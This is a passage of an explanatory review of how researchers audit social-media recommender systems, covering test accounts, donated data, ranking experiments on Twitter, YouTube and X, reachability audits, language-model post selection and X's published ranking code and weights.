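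The paper reports high accuracy but gives no figures. Even if the method worked on a real platform, it could only choose among the types of recommender the researcher had included, and a feed that combines several predictions with filters and advertisements may match none of them. The method would also identify only a general type of recommender, not the reason for a particular recommendation.

### Artificial users, willing donors and alert platforms

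Test accounts give researchers more control but behave less realistically than people. Vombatkere and colleagues compared data donated by people with data from five automated accounts. Two of these accounts had a 50% chance of liking any video and a 50% chance of following its creator, far above the donors' rates. Across all five accounts, 31% of the videos received met one of the conditions for personalization, compared with more than half for people. Likes that follow no pattern may give a recommender little information for personalizing videos.

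Donated data comes from real users, but they choose to take part. The volunteers in Mozilla's study had installed its RegretsReporter tool, so many of them presumably already had complaints about YouTube. Random assignment keeps the comparison between buttons fair, but it doesn't make the volunteers typical of YouTube users. Donated records also have gaps. The 347 TikTok users had viewed 4.9 million different videos, but researchers could get details of only 4.1 million because the others had been deleted or made private. If TikTok had removed some of those for breaking its rules, an audit of harmful content would miss some of the videos it was meant to find.

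Platforms also change while researchers study them. TikTok altered the structure of its web pages several times during the 2025 tests, and Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months repeating earlier work. Recommendations to identical accounts were 35% similar in the 2022 study but 10% similar in the 2025 tests, so a difference that was detectable in 2022 might now be lost in the noise.

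A platform may also detect the test accounts and ban them. TikTok banned five towards the end of the 2025 study and 15 more afterwards, and it banned accounts in Italy so quickly that the researchers had to give up there. They suspect that TikTok identified the accounts by the servers used to simulate their locations. Platforms have good reason to ban automated accounts, since propagandists use them too.

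A company could deceive auditors more effectively by sending their test accounts a more wholesome feed than by banning them. A control account wouldn't expose this, because it would get the same treatment. The two feeds might become more alike, and the auditor would report that the platform hardly responded to behaviour. The bans are evidence that TikTok can recognize some test accounts, but not that it gave any of them a special feed. To check for special treatment, researchers could compare test accounts with donated records from people who behave in similar ways. They could also experiment on volunteers' own accounts, as Mozilla did, which a platform would find harder to single out.

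### Positive and null results

Suppose accounts that like cookery videos repeatedly receive more cookery than their controls, by a margin larger than the differences among the controls. This suggests that liking influenced recommendations for accounts of that kind at that time, although, as with any black-box test, the result doesn't show which stage of the system responded. The likes may also have worked indirectly, since an account that receives a little more cookery will watch more of it, and the extra viewing may have caused the rest of the increase.

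Feeds reveal even less about a company's purpose. In *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023), Zannettou and colleagues found that donors were less likely to finish videos from accounts they followed. They suggested that TikTok limits such videos to get people to watch to the end. That may be true, but feeds may also contain few of these videos because the accounts a person follows post too little to fill a feed.

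Null results need even more care, because a study can easily miss a real effect. Liu and colleagues used five accounts for each method and topic. After accounts that had watched criticism of religion switched to neutral news, the topic's share of the recommendations beside a video fell from 28% to 6%, but the drop was not statistically significant. With only five accounts, an exact test can reach significance at the usual 5% level only if all five move in the same direction.

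The platform may also never have received the signal, which would explain why the records TikTok gave Mosnar and colleagues lacked likes and follows for most accounts. The same data were missing for ordinary accounts that used only the website, while likes made in the mobile app were recorded as expected. A finding that likes on the website had little effect therefore does not show how much effect likes in the app have.

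Even a signal that reaches the recommender may add no new information. If an account has watched a cookery video to the end, the recommender may already predict an interest in cookery, so a like will hardly change the prediction. A like might change it a great deal if the account had skipped the video after two seconds. Redundant signals caused the same problem for attribution in the example of the two *Star Wars* films.

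A null result is more convincing when the same accounts respond to the same action elsewhere. Pressing "Not interested" sharply changed the homepages of Liu and colleagues' test accounts, so YouTube must have received the signal. This makes it more likely that the recommendations beside a playing video depend less on the button, perhaps because they depend mainly on the video itself. Neither YouTube experiment tested that explanation by varying the playing video.

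## How much of what people see is due to the algorithm rather than to their own choices?

A recommender system learns from clicks, and people mostly click on what it has shown them. A user's viewing history therefore can't show how many cooking videos she would have watched if the platform had ordered its videos differently.

Counting clicks on recommendations can overstate the algorithm's influence. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) describes people who visit Amazon for winter gloves and click on a recommended winter hat. Some of them would have searched for a hat anyway, so the recommendation saved them a search but didn't cause them to view the hat. Earlier counts put recommenders' share of websites' activity and revenue at roughly 10% to 30%, but the share that recommendations caused may be much lower.

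### An effect needs a baseline

A ranking policy is the whole procedure that chooses and orders the items in a feed. The effect of a policy is the difference in some outcome for the same people under two policies:

effect of policy A compared with policy B = average of [*Y*ᵢ(A) − *Y*ᵢ(B)]

*Y*ᵢ(A) is person *i*'s outcome if policy A fills her feed, and *Y*ᵢ(B) is her outcome under policy B. Nobody can have both feeds in the same week, so researchers randomly assign people to A or B and compare the groups' average outcomes.

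The answer depends as much on the baseline used for comparison as on the feed the algorithm produces. In an invented example, angry political posts make up 12% of a feed ranked by predicted engagement.

| Baseline | Angry political posts under the baseline | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts from followed accounts | 8% | +4 points |
| Random posts from the whole platform | 3% | +9 points |
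| An algorithm that ranks by replies alone | 15% | −3 points |

To measure an algorithm's effect, researchers most often use the chronological feed as the baseline, partly because some platforms offer one. This baseline isn't neutral, because it favours accounts that post often, and a user may have found many of the accounts she follows through earlier recommendations.

The definition also does not give a percentage of viewing that is "due to the algorithm". If a user watches a boxing video only because the platform recommends it, and the platform recommends it only because she follows boxing, removing either cause would prevent the viewing. Each cause therefore accounts for 100% of the viewing, and the two shares would add up to 200%.

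### Twitter's chronological group

When Twitter introduced its personalized timeline in 2016, it left out a random 1% of users, who kept seeing the newest posts from the accounts they followed. The group included nearly two million daily active accounts. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared it with a sample of 4% of the other accounts. Their measure was

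amplification = (share of the ranked group who saw the posts ÷ share of the chronological group who saw them) − 1

If 30% of the ranked group and 20% of the chronological group saw a party's posts, the amplification was 50%. A post counted as seen if half of it stayed on the screen for half a second.

The team applied this measure to 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries, from April to August 2020. Ranking increased the reach of every major party. In six of the countries, it helped the largest mainstream right-wing party more than the largest mainstream left-wing one. The gap was widest in Canada, where ranking increased reach by 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals, and in Britain, where the increases were 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. Germany showed no significant difference. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than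 moderate ones.

For individual politicians, however, the team found no significant link between party and amplification. The party and individual results can differ because a party's figure counts each reader once, however many of its politicians she sees. For example, if two politicians from the same party each reach 100 people in chronological feeds, with no overlap, and 200 in ranked feeds, each has an amplification of 100%. The party's amplification is 0% if the ranked feeds show both politicians to the same 200 people, but 100% if they reach 400 different people. One party could therefore gain more than another even if the algorithm amplified their individual politicians equally.

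The two groups also influenced each other, since people with chronological feeds still saw posts that people with ranked feeds had shared. Huszár and colleagues expected this to shrink the differences between the groups, which would make their figures underestimates, but they did not prove it. Twitter had also used earlier comparisons between the groups to improve its ranking, so the ranking that the study measured kept changing.

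### Bots with real viewing histories

Outsiders had no such group on YouTube, so Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) used test accounts that copied real people in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They chose 125 viewing histories, each 120 videos long, from a panel of 87,988 Americans. Of these, 32 came from centrists and 93 from viewers of far-right news, who made up a far smaller share of the panel.

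Four accounts watched the first 60 videos in each person's history, so YouTube had the same evidence about all of them. One account then watched the person's next 60 videos. Of the other three, one always chose the top video in the sidebar, one a random video from the sidebar, and one a random video from the homepage.

On average, the accounts that followed a rule watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the account that copied the person. The gap was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, whether the account had watched 30 or 120 videos before the switch. They lasted longer on the homepage, especially after the longer history.

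Hosseinmardi and colleagues concluded that what people watch mostly reflects their own preferences, and that recommendations have, if anything, a moderating influence. This conclusion is stronger than the comparison supports. They call the gap between the copying account and the others the user's "preference", but the real user chose those videos while YouTube was recommending videos to her, so her history was already partly shaped by the algorithm. The experiment compares someone who picks and searches with someone who accepts whatever comes next. It is good evidence that YouTube was not pulling passive viewers towards extremes in this period, but it can't show what the heavy viewers would have watched on a YouTube with no recommender.

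The way the histories were chosen may also have widened the gap. The researchers classified each history by all 120 videos, including the second 60, which they later used for the comparison. This made people in the far-right group likely to have watched a lot of far-right video in that second half, but it had no similar effect on the accounts that followed a rule.

### Switching a feed off and on

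During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the switch substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes.

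That result shows only what happens when a platform turns ranking off, so it doesn't rule out an effect of the algorithm. If ranking has already led people to follow new accounts, a chronological feed will keep showing them those accounts. Gauthier and colleagues therefore tested the effects of turning ranking on as well as off, in a study of X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023. X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, and the researchers paid people to use one of them, chosen at random, for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, about three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand.

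| Change compared with people who kept their old feed | Algorithm switched on (up to 1,206 people) | Algorithm switched off (up to 3,759 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 point |
| Had no positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

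All the changes in the first column were statistically significant, and none in the second was. The second group was three times as large, so sample size is unlikely to explain the lack of an effect there. Neither switch changed which party people supported or how much they disliked the other party.

The accounts people followed may explain the difference. Among people who switched the algorithm on, the share of posts from conservative accounts became 9 percentage points higher, even in the chronological version of their feed, than among those who had stayed chronological. They would have kept receiving these posts after switching the algorithm off again. But the researchers did not switch it on and later off for the same people, so this explanation combines evidence from two different groups. People who had deliberately chosen a chronological feed may also respond differently to an algorithm.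 The difference remained after adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits, but this adjustment cannot account for unrecorded ones.

The results describe X in the summer of 2023, more than six months after Elon Musk bought the company. They seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to establish this reliably.

### Comparing a feed with what people say they want

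Following an account is a crude way to express a preference, because it brings in posts the user would rather skip. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) therefore asked people about individual posts. In February 2023, for each of 806 Twitter users, they collected the first ten posts in the user's ranked timeline and the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about their own two sets of posts, shown in random order, including whether they wanted to see posts like them.

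The ranked posts were angrier than the chronological ones by 0.47 standard deviations and more hostile to the reader's political opponents or allies by 0.24. They also made readers feel worse about the other side, by 0.17. Readers said they wanted the ranked posts slightly more overall (0.06) but the ranked political posts less (−0.18), even though Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked timeline made people spend more time on the platform.

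Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline for each reader from the ten posts the reader said they most wanted. It was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the ranked one, but mostly because it had fewer posts from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. The proportion of posts attacking the other side hardly changed. When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without hostility, the timeline became much less hostile without this drawback.

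The study had only about 20 posts per person to choose from, and engagement ranking had selected half of them. A larger pool might have included civil posts from the other political side that people would have welcomed. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Stated preferences can be inaccurate too, since people may say in a survey that they want less anger than they actually do.

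### Reordering a feed without the platform

All these comparisons change many properties of a feed at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed a single kind of content, without X's help. Their 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that intercepted X's algorithmic feed, had a language model score the posts, and reordered them. This made the first load about three seconds slower.

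The language model checked posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. A political post counted as a target if it expressed at least four of them. One experiment, with 727 people, moved the targets far down the feed. The other, with 529 people, inserted extra targets taken from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had its own control group and ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with no changes to the feeds in the first three days.

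Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer target posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to the rise in hostility between American parties over about three years. Both intervals come close to zero, so the effects could be much smaller, but chance is a less likely explanation because showing fewer and more of these posts had opposite effects in two separate experiments. Three-quarters of participants said the extension had not affected their experience, so few can have adjusted their answers to please the researchers.

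Anger and sadness also rose and fell with the number of target posts while people were scrolling, but surveys after the experiment found no lasting change in emotions.

### Why the conclusions differ

| Study | What it compared | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Huszár and colleagues | Ranked and chronological feeds, after four years | How many people saw a party's posts |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues | Accepting recommendations and copying a real person | Partisanship of the videos watched |
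| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranked and chronological feeds, for seven weeks | Political attitudes and follows |
| Milli and colleagues | Ranked, chronological and stated-preference feeds, at one moment | Tone of the posts and readers' reactions |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X's feed with and without reordering, for a week | Feelings about the other party |

The YouTube and Twitter results could both hold on one platform, even though they look like opposites. In the invented example, angry political posts made up 12% of the ranked feed and 8% of the chronological one. A person who seeks out arguments might choose such posts for 20% of her reading. The ranked feed would then show her 4 percentage points more of them than the chronological feed, but 8 points less than she would choose herself.

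The findings on hostility between parties are harder to reconcile. Milli and colleagues asked for reactions straight after each post, which would catch feelings that fade within minutes. But Piccardi and colleagues found an effect after their experiment had ended, while Gauthier and colleagues found none after seven weeks of X's own algorithm. A stronger intervention might explain the difference, since Piccardi and colleagues' reordering cut people's exposure to the target posts by 91%. However, the group that received only 23% more of those posts reacted about as much. Timing might also matter, because the Piccardi experiment ran during a presidential campaign and the Gauthier experiment ran the year before.

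None of these experiments measures what would happen if a whole platform changed its policy. Milli and colleagues point out that engagement ranking rewards people for writing certain kinds of post, and those posts then appear in chronological feeds too. If everyone switched to a chronological feed, writers might adapt, and the effect could be larger than experiments on individuals show.

### Reachability and stability

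These experiments measure an algorithm's influence on people, but people also influence the algorithm. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) treats both directions in the same way. An auditor decides what to change, which outcome to observe and how to turn it into a number. If she changes the recommendations and observes how users respond, the audit resembles a feed experiment. If she changes users' ratings and observes the recommendations, she can measure how much control users have.

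Reachability is the highest probability with which a user could get a particular item recommended by changing her own ratings:

reachability of item *j* = max over *f* of *P*(the system recommends *j* to her, if she rates items by strategy *f*)

Stability is the degree to which her recommendations stay the same when somebody else changes their ratings. Sharma and colleagues calculate its opposite:

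instability = max over *f* of the distance between her recommendations if the other user rates by *f* and her recommendations now

Each measure has a future version and a past version. In the future version, the user rates differently for the next few rounds, and the system chooses new items in response. In the past version, the auditor keeps the items the user received, changes the ratings she gave them and retrains the recommender.

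The two versions apply to different complaints. If a woman sees only cat videos, but giving past cat videos low ratings would have made her feed more varied, she may have caused this herself. If she now starts watching dog videos and still gets only cat videos, she lacks control over her future recommendations, whatever caused the present ones.

Finding the maximum by trial and error would take too long. An auditor with full access to the model can use its gradient, which shows how fast the item's probability changes with each rating. She adjusts the ratings slightly in the direction that raises the probability fastest, recalculates and repeats. For matrix factorization, if the numbers that describe the items stay fixed, past reachability has no lower local maximum where this method could get stuck. For past stability, if the numbers that describe the users stay fixed instead, extreme ratings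 always cause the largest disturbance, so she can limit her search to combinations of the lowest and highest ratings.

With black-box access she has to estimate the gradient from the outputs. She describes her rating strategy by a list of numbers, *θ*, picks a random direction, *z*, and tries a small step of size *ε* each way:

slope in direction *z* ≈ [*P*(*θ* + *εz*) − *P*(*θ* − *εz*)] ÷ 2*ε*

If the item's probability is 0.012 after one step and 0.008 after the other, and *ε* is 0.1, the slope is 0.02, so she moves in the first direction and tries again. On MovieLens film ratings, this method found smaller gains in past reachability than the true gradient did, but matched it for past stability. The method still needs more access than most outsiders have. A test account receives a handful of recommendations without their probabilities, and only the company can edit old ratings and retrain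 its model.

Sharma and colleagues also varied how randomly the recommender chose. In their model, the probability of an item is proportional to exp(*β* × score), so a higher *β* means less randomness. If new ratings raise one item's score by 0.5 relative to another's, the odds between them grow about 1.5-fold when *β* is 0.8 and 12-fold when *β* is 5. The measured gains were likewise larger at the higher *β*. At 0.8, users could in most cases raise an item's probability only slightly, and at best about tenfold. At 5, several gains were around a thousandfold. Less randomness also made recommendations more stable on average. The paper's conclusion that more randomness increases reachability contradicts these measurements.

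An item's probability can rise a thousandfold only if it started below one in a thousand, so such a gain is less impressive than it sounds. Reachability also assumes that the user finds the best strategy, but few people would know which films to rate badly to get a particular documentary recommended.

Users had more reachability but less stability with matrix factorization than with a recurrent neural network, which processes ratings in sequence. A recommender that users can easily influence may therefore also be easier for a stranger to manipulate, although two models are too few to establish a rule.

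### An author's identity or an author's words

Recommenders also affect whose posts people see. If a system favours older authors, it may be responding to their age or to the kinds of posts they write. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two influences in language models that select posts. They used 10,000 Twitter posts by 1,000 people who had reported their age, sex, race, politics and five other traits in a survey.

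Three models, GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, repeatedly chose ten posts from a set of 100. The researchers varied the instructions, for example by asking for "popular" or "controversial" posts, and the information supplied. Sometimes a model received only the text, sometimes also likes, reposts and follower counts, and sometimes the author's traits as well. Every model was given the same sets of posts in every condition.

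Even with the text alone, the choices were uneven across groups of authors. Authors aged 65 and over had a share of the chosen posts 3.5 percentage points higher than their share of the rejected ones. The gap was +3.8 points for authors on the left, +2.6 for those on the right and −4.9 for centrists. Black authors' share was 1.6 to 2.7 points lower among the chosen posts, depending on the model.

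The content of posts explains part of the link between authors' traits and which posts the models selected. The models were much more likely to select posts about news and social issues, which made up 49% of posts by authors aged 65 and over but only 15% of those by authors under 25. When Pagan and colleagues adjusted for topic, length, tone and similar features, the links between traits and selection shrank by a median of 33%, and about a third of the significant links were no longer significant. The remaining links may reflect unmeasured features of the writing, or the models may have picked up clues to who the authors were.

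Adding likes and follower counts generally widened the existing gaps, though it reduced the advantage of older authors. Then adding the authors' traits changed little. The influence of these signals depended on the instructions. When the models were instructed to find "controversial" posts, the text accounted for 72% of the total skew and the platform data for 15%. For "engaging" posts, the figures were 29% and 58%.

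Pagan and colleagues conclude that hiding authors' traits from a model doesn't make it neutral. Their results support this, since the gaps appeared when the models had only the text. The evidence that the traits matter little is weaker, because the researchers always added them last. If a post's wording and likes already carry most of the information in "aged 70", the label will add little, just as a second *Star Wars* film added nothing to a history that contained the first. A more direct test would change only the age given for a post's author.

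The models had no information about readers, so the experiment covers ranking in general rather than personalized feeds. Newer models have also replaced the three it tested, and some groups of authors were small, with only 17 Asian authors.

### From an effect to a reason

Pagan and colleagues could distinguish between sources of bias because they controlled what each model received. An experiment that swaps one feed for another changes every part of the ranking policy at once, so it doesn't separate the effects of each part. Huszár and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking favoured the right but did not find out why. They suggested that it might be because parties use Twitter differently.

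X's feed in 2023 raises the same difficulty. Posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological one, and were about 20% more likely to be conservative. X might have favoured conservative posts directly, or it might have favoured posts that attract many responses, or political activists, whose posts appeared 27% more often. Any of these policies could have made both the feed and people's opinions more conservative.

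Piccardi and colleagues isolated one property of posts, but they chose it themselves, and X's algorithm may not use it. In their data, political posts received more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts received no more than moderate ones. A system that ranked by engagement could therefore have shown people more hostile posts just because it showed them more political posts. To find out whether hostility itself affected ranking, a researcher would have to compare hostile and moderate posts with the same predicted engagement, or read the ranking formula.

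## What does published source code reveal?

Experiments that swap one feed for another can't show which part of the ranking caused the difference. Source code might show this, because programmers have to write down a rule before a computer can follow it. X was the first very large platform to publish much of its recommender's code, and its releases are the best test so far of how many of the reasons behind recommendations an outsider can find by reading the code.

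### Two repositories

X has published two collections of code on GitHub, a website where programmers share software. The second contains a rewritten system, so findings about one may not apply to the other.

| Date | Repository | What X published |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | the-algorithm | Large parts of the path from candidates to feed |
| July 2023 | the-algorithm | An update |
| September 2025 | the-algorithm | 65,319 new lines, including code that connects the feed to Grok, X's language model |
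| January 2026 | x-algorithm | A rewritten system that ranks posts with a transformer |
| May 2026 | x-algorithm | A small trained version of the ranking model, called Phoenix |
| August 2026 | x-algorithm | Ranking weights and code for filtering posts |

X's description of the first repository lists programs that gather candidates, a neural network that ranks them, and services that filter and mix the results. The 2023 ranking weights were in a separate repository for machine learning models. According to *A Code-Level Audit of X*, a reply had 27 times the weight of a like, or 150 times if the post's author engaged with that reply. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* pointed out that platforms change their weights often, so a published table is useful only while the company keeps it up to date.

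The second repository started much smaller, with about 100 files and just under 10,000 lines, compared with roughly 615,000 lines in the older one (Paul, *X open sources Grok-based For You recommendation algorithm under Apache-2.0 license*). In the May update, X (2026) described a post's score as a weighted sum of predicted responses but didn't give the weights. The file that held them was missing (helloai, *X just open sourced its algorithm*). X added working weights on 13 August, according to Antipov (2026, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*).

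### Walking backwards from the feed

In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the September 2025 version of the-algorithm. They left out x-algorithm, which appeared after they had started. Reading 615,000 lines from top to bottom would have been impractical, so they began with the finished feed and traced each decision back to its source:

1. List the components that X had described as active or new, such as Grok.
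2. Start from the code that assembles the feed and find where it uses each component.
3. Check that the current feed can reach the component, and set it aside if not.
4. Follow every signal the component uses until its source turns up in the repository or the trail leaves it.
5. Classify the component, and record every missing source as a dead end.

The third step, the reachability check, is necessary because old code often stays in a repository after programmers stop using it. Suppose one file contains a rule that doubles the score of posts with photos, but the current feed never runs that file. Someone who searched the repository for "photo" would find the rule and wrongly conclude that X favours photos.

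Bekavac and Mayer sorted the components that passed this check into four classes:

| Class | What an outsider can find | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I. Fully inspectable | The rule and its numbers | A limit of 48 hours on a post's age |
| II. Parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the numbers in use | A factor that lowers posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow |
| III. Interface only | That another service makes a decision, and what it returns | Grok's labels for a post |
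| IV. Opaque | Only a name | A table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into the feed |

They then followed one reply, written by an author with a paid blue checkmark, towards a viewer who doesn't follow her. A program that merges about 35 sources retrieves the reply, and hard-coded rules remove it if it is too old or the viewer has already seen it. Other services attach the author's checkmark status and a measure of how well the post suits the viewer. A model called Navi, which X did not release, predicts 15 kinds of response, and the weighted sum of these is the base score. The code multiplies that score by 0.75 because the viewer doesn't follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply:

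0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625

If the base score were 0.40, the final score would be 0.225, so an original post from a followed account could outrank the reply with a base score of 0.23. An outsider can see from the code that the ranking takes into account whether a post is a reply and whether the user follows the account that posted it. But 0.75 is only the default, and X can change it while the system is running or use different numbers for different groups of users.

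The code contains 30 ranking weights, all with a default of 0.0. If X used those values, every post would score zero, so the defaults reveal little about the actual weights. The permitted ranges are slightly more informative. The weight on a predicted report must lie between −20,000 and 0, so a predicted report can never raise a post's score. But 22 of the weights can take any value from −10,000 to 10,000, so readers can't tell from the code whether those predicted responses raise or lower a post's score.

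### Dead ends and abandoned code

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends, where code that the feed can reach depends on something outside the release. The missing parts include the ranking models, the values of the weights, the switches that turn components on and off, and the whole product behind a video carousel. The components that select and order posts mostly depend on unreleased parts.

Several of the gaps in the published code concern Grok. When X switches this part of the system on, it attaches 13 annotations to each post, covering matters such as spam, violence, low quality and "slop". The release doesn't define these terms, so an author whose post disappeared as spam couldn't learn why it was classed that way. A label's name is weak evidence of its meaning. Bekavac and Mayer cite leaked files of Meta's AI agent Muse, in which a "safety blocklist" included the websites of the *New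 York Times*, the BBC and the Associated Press.

Another Grok annotation labels a post's political inclination as left, right or neutral. According to a programmer's comment, X uses this label only for metrics. The released code supports this, since no filter, multiplier or model input depends on the label. The code can also record how many posts with each label a viewer receives, but this is off by default. Bekavac and Mayer couldn't determine whether unreleased services use those records.

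The history of the code can be more revealing than any one version. In March 2023, if an author had a blue checkmark, the default settings multiplied the scores of their posts by 4 for followers and by 2 for everyone else. By 2025 those multipliers were gone, but the ranking model still took the author's checkmark status as an input. The model may have learned to raise such posts, lower them or ignore the checkmark, but outsiders could no longer read the effect in the code. The European Commission has fined X partly over the checkmark, but not over its effect on ranking.

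The reachability check can also prevent false accusations. In code that the 2025 feed no longer used, Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to parameters that the current version doesn't define. All 36 had definitions in the July 2023 version. Some belonged to filters against posts from "competitor" accounts, and an auditor who skipped the check might have reported that X was still hiding its competitors' posts. However, the check follows only the connections in the published code, which may differ from those on X's servers.

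### The weights of August 2026

Li and Gao, whose study of misinformation appears below, report that X's August release cut the weight on replies from 13.5 to 5.0. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author read the new code with the help of AI, also gives a base weight of 5. But the code adds 15 for original posts whose author and viewer follow each other.

| Predicted response | Weight in August 2026 |
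|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Reply to an original post by a mutual follow | 20 |
| Copying the link | 20 |
| Report | −234 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |

The weight did fall for most posts, but for mutual follows' original posts it is higher than the old 13.5. Nobody outside X can tell from the releases when the weights changed, because the 2025 code contained only zeros for them. The new weights also apply to predictions from a different model, so they are not exactly comparable with those from 2023.

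The new weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, so rare responses need large weights to have any effect. Suppose a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. With weights of 0.5 for a like and −234 for a report, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts 0.0234. The two nearly cancel, although the predicted chance of a like is 500 times that of a report. Some readers misunderstood the weights and divided 234 by 0.5 to claim that one report cancels 468 likes. Antipov's headline similarly states that copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like.

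The August code also contains rules that apply after the sum. Successive posts by the same author keep 100%, 62.5%, 43.75% and 34% of their scores, which fits the formula

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ

where *k* is the number of earlier posts by that author. Another rule can lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around the fifteenth place in the feed. For that post, "we are giving a small account a chance" would be a faithful explanation, and one that no analysis of the viewer's history could have produced.

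Comparing the August release with the gaps in the 2025 code gives a mixed result:

| Missing from the 2025 release | In x-algorithm since August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Values of the ranking weights | Published |
| Settings that switch components on or off | Defaults published for at least some |
| The trained ranking model | A small version, but not the one in use |
| Grok's instructions and label definitions | Still missing |

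Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X withheld the systems that use Grok to predict rule violations, so that spammers couldn't learn to evade them. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the code, adds that X replaced several cutoffs for the severity of a violation with 9.99. The guide is a weak source, but its list of omissions agrees with X's own account on the main point.

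X also began testing a page called "Under the Hood", where some users can download the labels that may have limited the reach of their accounts or posts. A creator could use the page and the code together to learn whether a demotion rule had applied to her post. But if Grok assigned the label, she still wouldn't know why.

### Testing a different formula

Published weights allow researchers to ask what would happen under another formula. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, rebuilt a small version of X's 2023 ranking to study tweets that link to unreliable news sites. They suspected that the problem lay in adding the predictions together, because enough predicted likes can make up for a lack of predicted replies. The probabilities here are invented, and the weights are those of 2023:

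| | Like (0.5) | Retweet (1) | Reply (13.5) | Weighted sum | Sum × gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet C | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.535 | 0.09 |
| Tweet D | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.505 | 0.37 |

Tweet C wins under the weighted sum. Li and Gao class likes and retweets as quick reactions, and replies and quotes as thoughtful ones. Their proposed remedy multiplies the sum by a gate:

gate = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(*T* − *θ*) ÷ *s*))

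*T* is the part of the sum that comes from replies and quotes, *θ* is a threshold, and *s* sets how gradually the gate opens. If *θ* is 0.3 and *s* is 0.1, the gate is 0.16 for Tweet C and 0.74 for Tweet D, so Tweet D ranks higher.

To test the gate, the researchers trained a ranking model on tweets about the 2024 US election. It used 18 features, while X's ranker used several thousand. They selected 2,500 tweets linking to low-credibility sites and 2,500 linking to mainstream news. They then converted each tweet's score into a number of exposures and ran every formula 100 times. A tweet with a median score received about 101 exposures.

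| Change to the formula | Change in low-credibility tweets' average exposure, relative to mainstream tweets |
|---|---|
| Add the gate | −37.8 |
| Let quick reactions count only in proportion to thoughtful ones | −16.1 |
| Penalize a high ratio of quick to thoughtful reactions | −2.6 |
| Halve the reply weight | +1.5 |

Changing the weights alone achieved little. Of 2,083 sets of weights, 74% increased the relative exposure of low-credibility tweets. The best set was three-quarters as effective as the gate, but only by counting nothing but quotes. The lower reply weight of August 2026 made no significant difference, although Li and Gao mention only the base weight, not the bonus for mutual follows.

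The simulation supports the point that a table of weights is an incomplete explanation without the formula that combines them. It is less convincing about misinformation. On X, the low-credibility tweets in the sample averaged a third as many impressions as the mainstream ones, and the simulation reproduced this. Li and Gao describe the gate as narrowing a gap between the two groups, but it seems to have pushed down tweets that were already getting fewer impressions.

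Li and Gao's explanation of the effect is also only partly right. They tried a placebo gate that required predicted likes and retweets instead of replies and quotes. Its effect was 12.1 exposures smaller than the real gate's, so it would still achieve about two-thirds of the reduction. Mainstream tweets had more predicted engagement overall, so most of the benefit may come from requiring engagement of any kind. When Li and Gao held total exposure fixed, the real gate cut the low-credibility tweets' share by only 5% to 8% at thresholds of 1 and 2.

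The gate did not specifically demote false claims. A language model rated the claims in 400 of the tweets, and the gate moved the misleading ones down slightly less than the rest. Tweets that X's users had corrected with Community Notes also relied less on quick reactions than similar tweets did. A reply takes more effort than a like, but people may reply because they are angry or want to correct a mistake, so a reply doesn't necessarily mean the original tweet is accurate.

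### When the model learns the rules

X wrote in May 2026 that it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from the new system. A hand-engineered feature is a piece of information that a programmer chose and named, such as the number of friends two users share. Phoenix instead receives a record of what a user liked, replied to and shared, and learns from it what predicts the user's next response.

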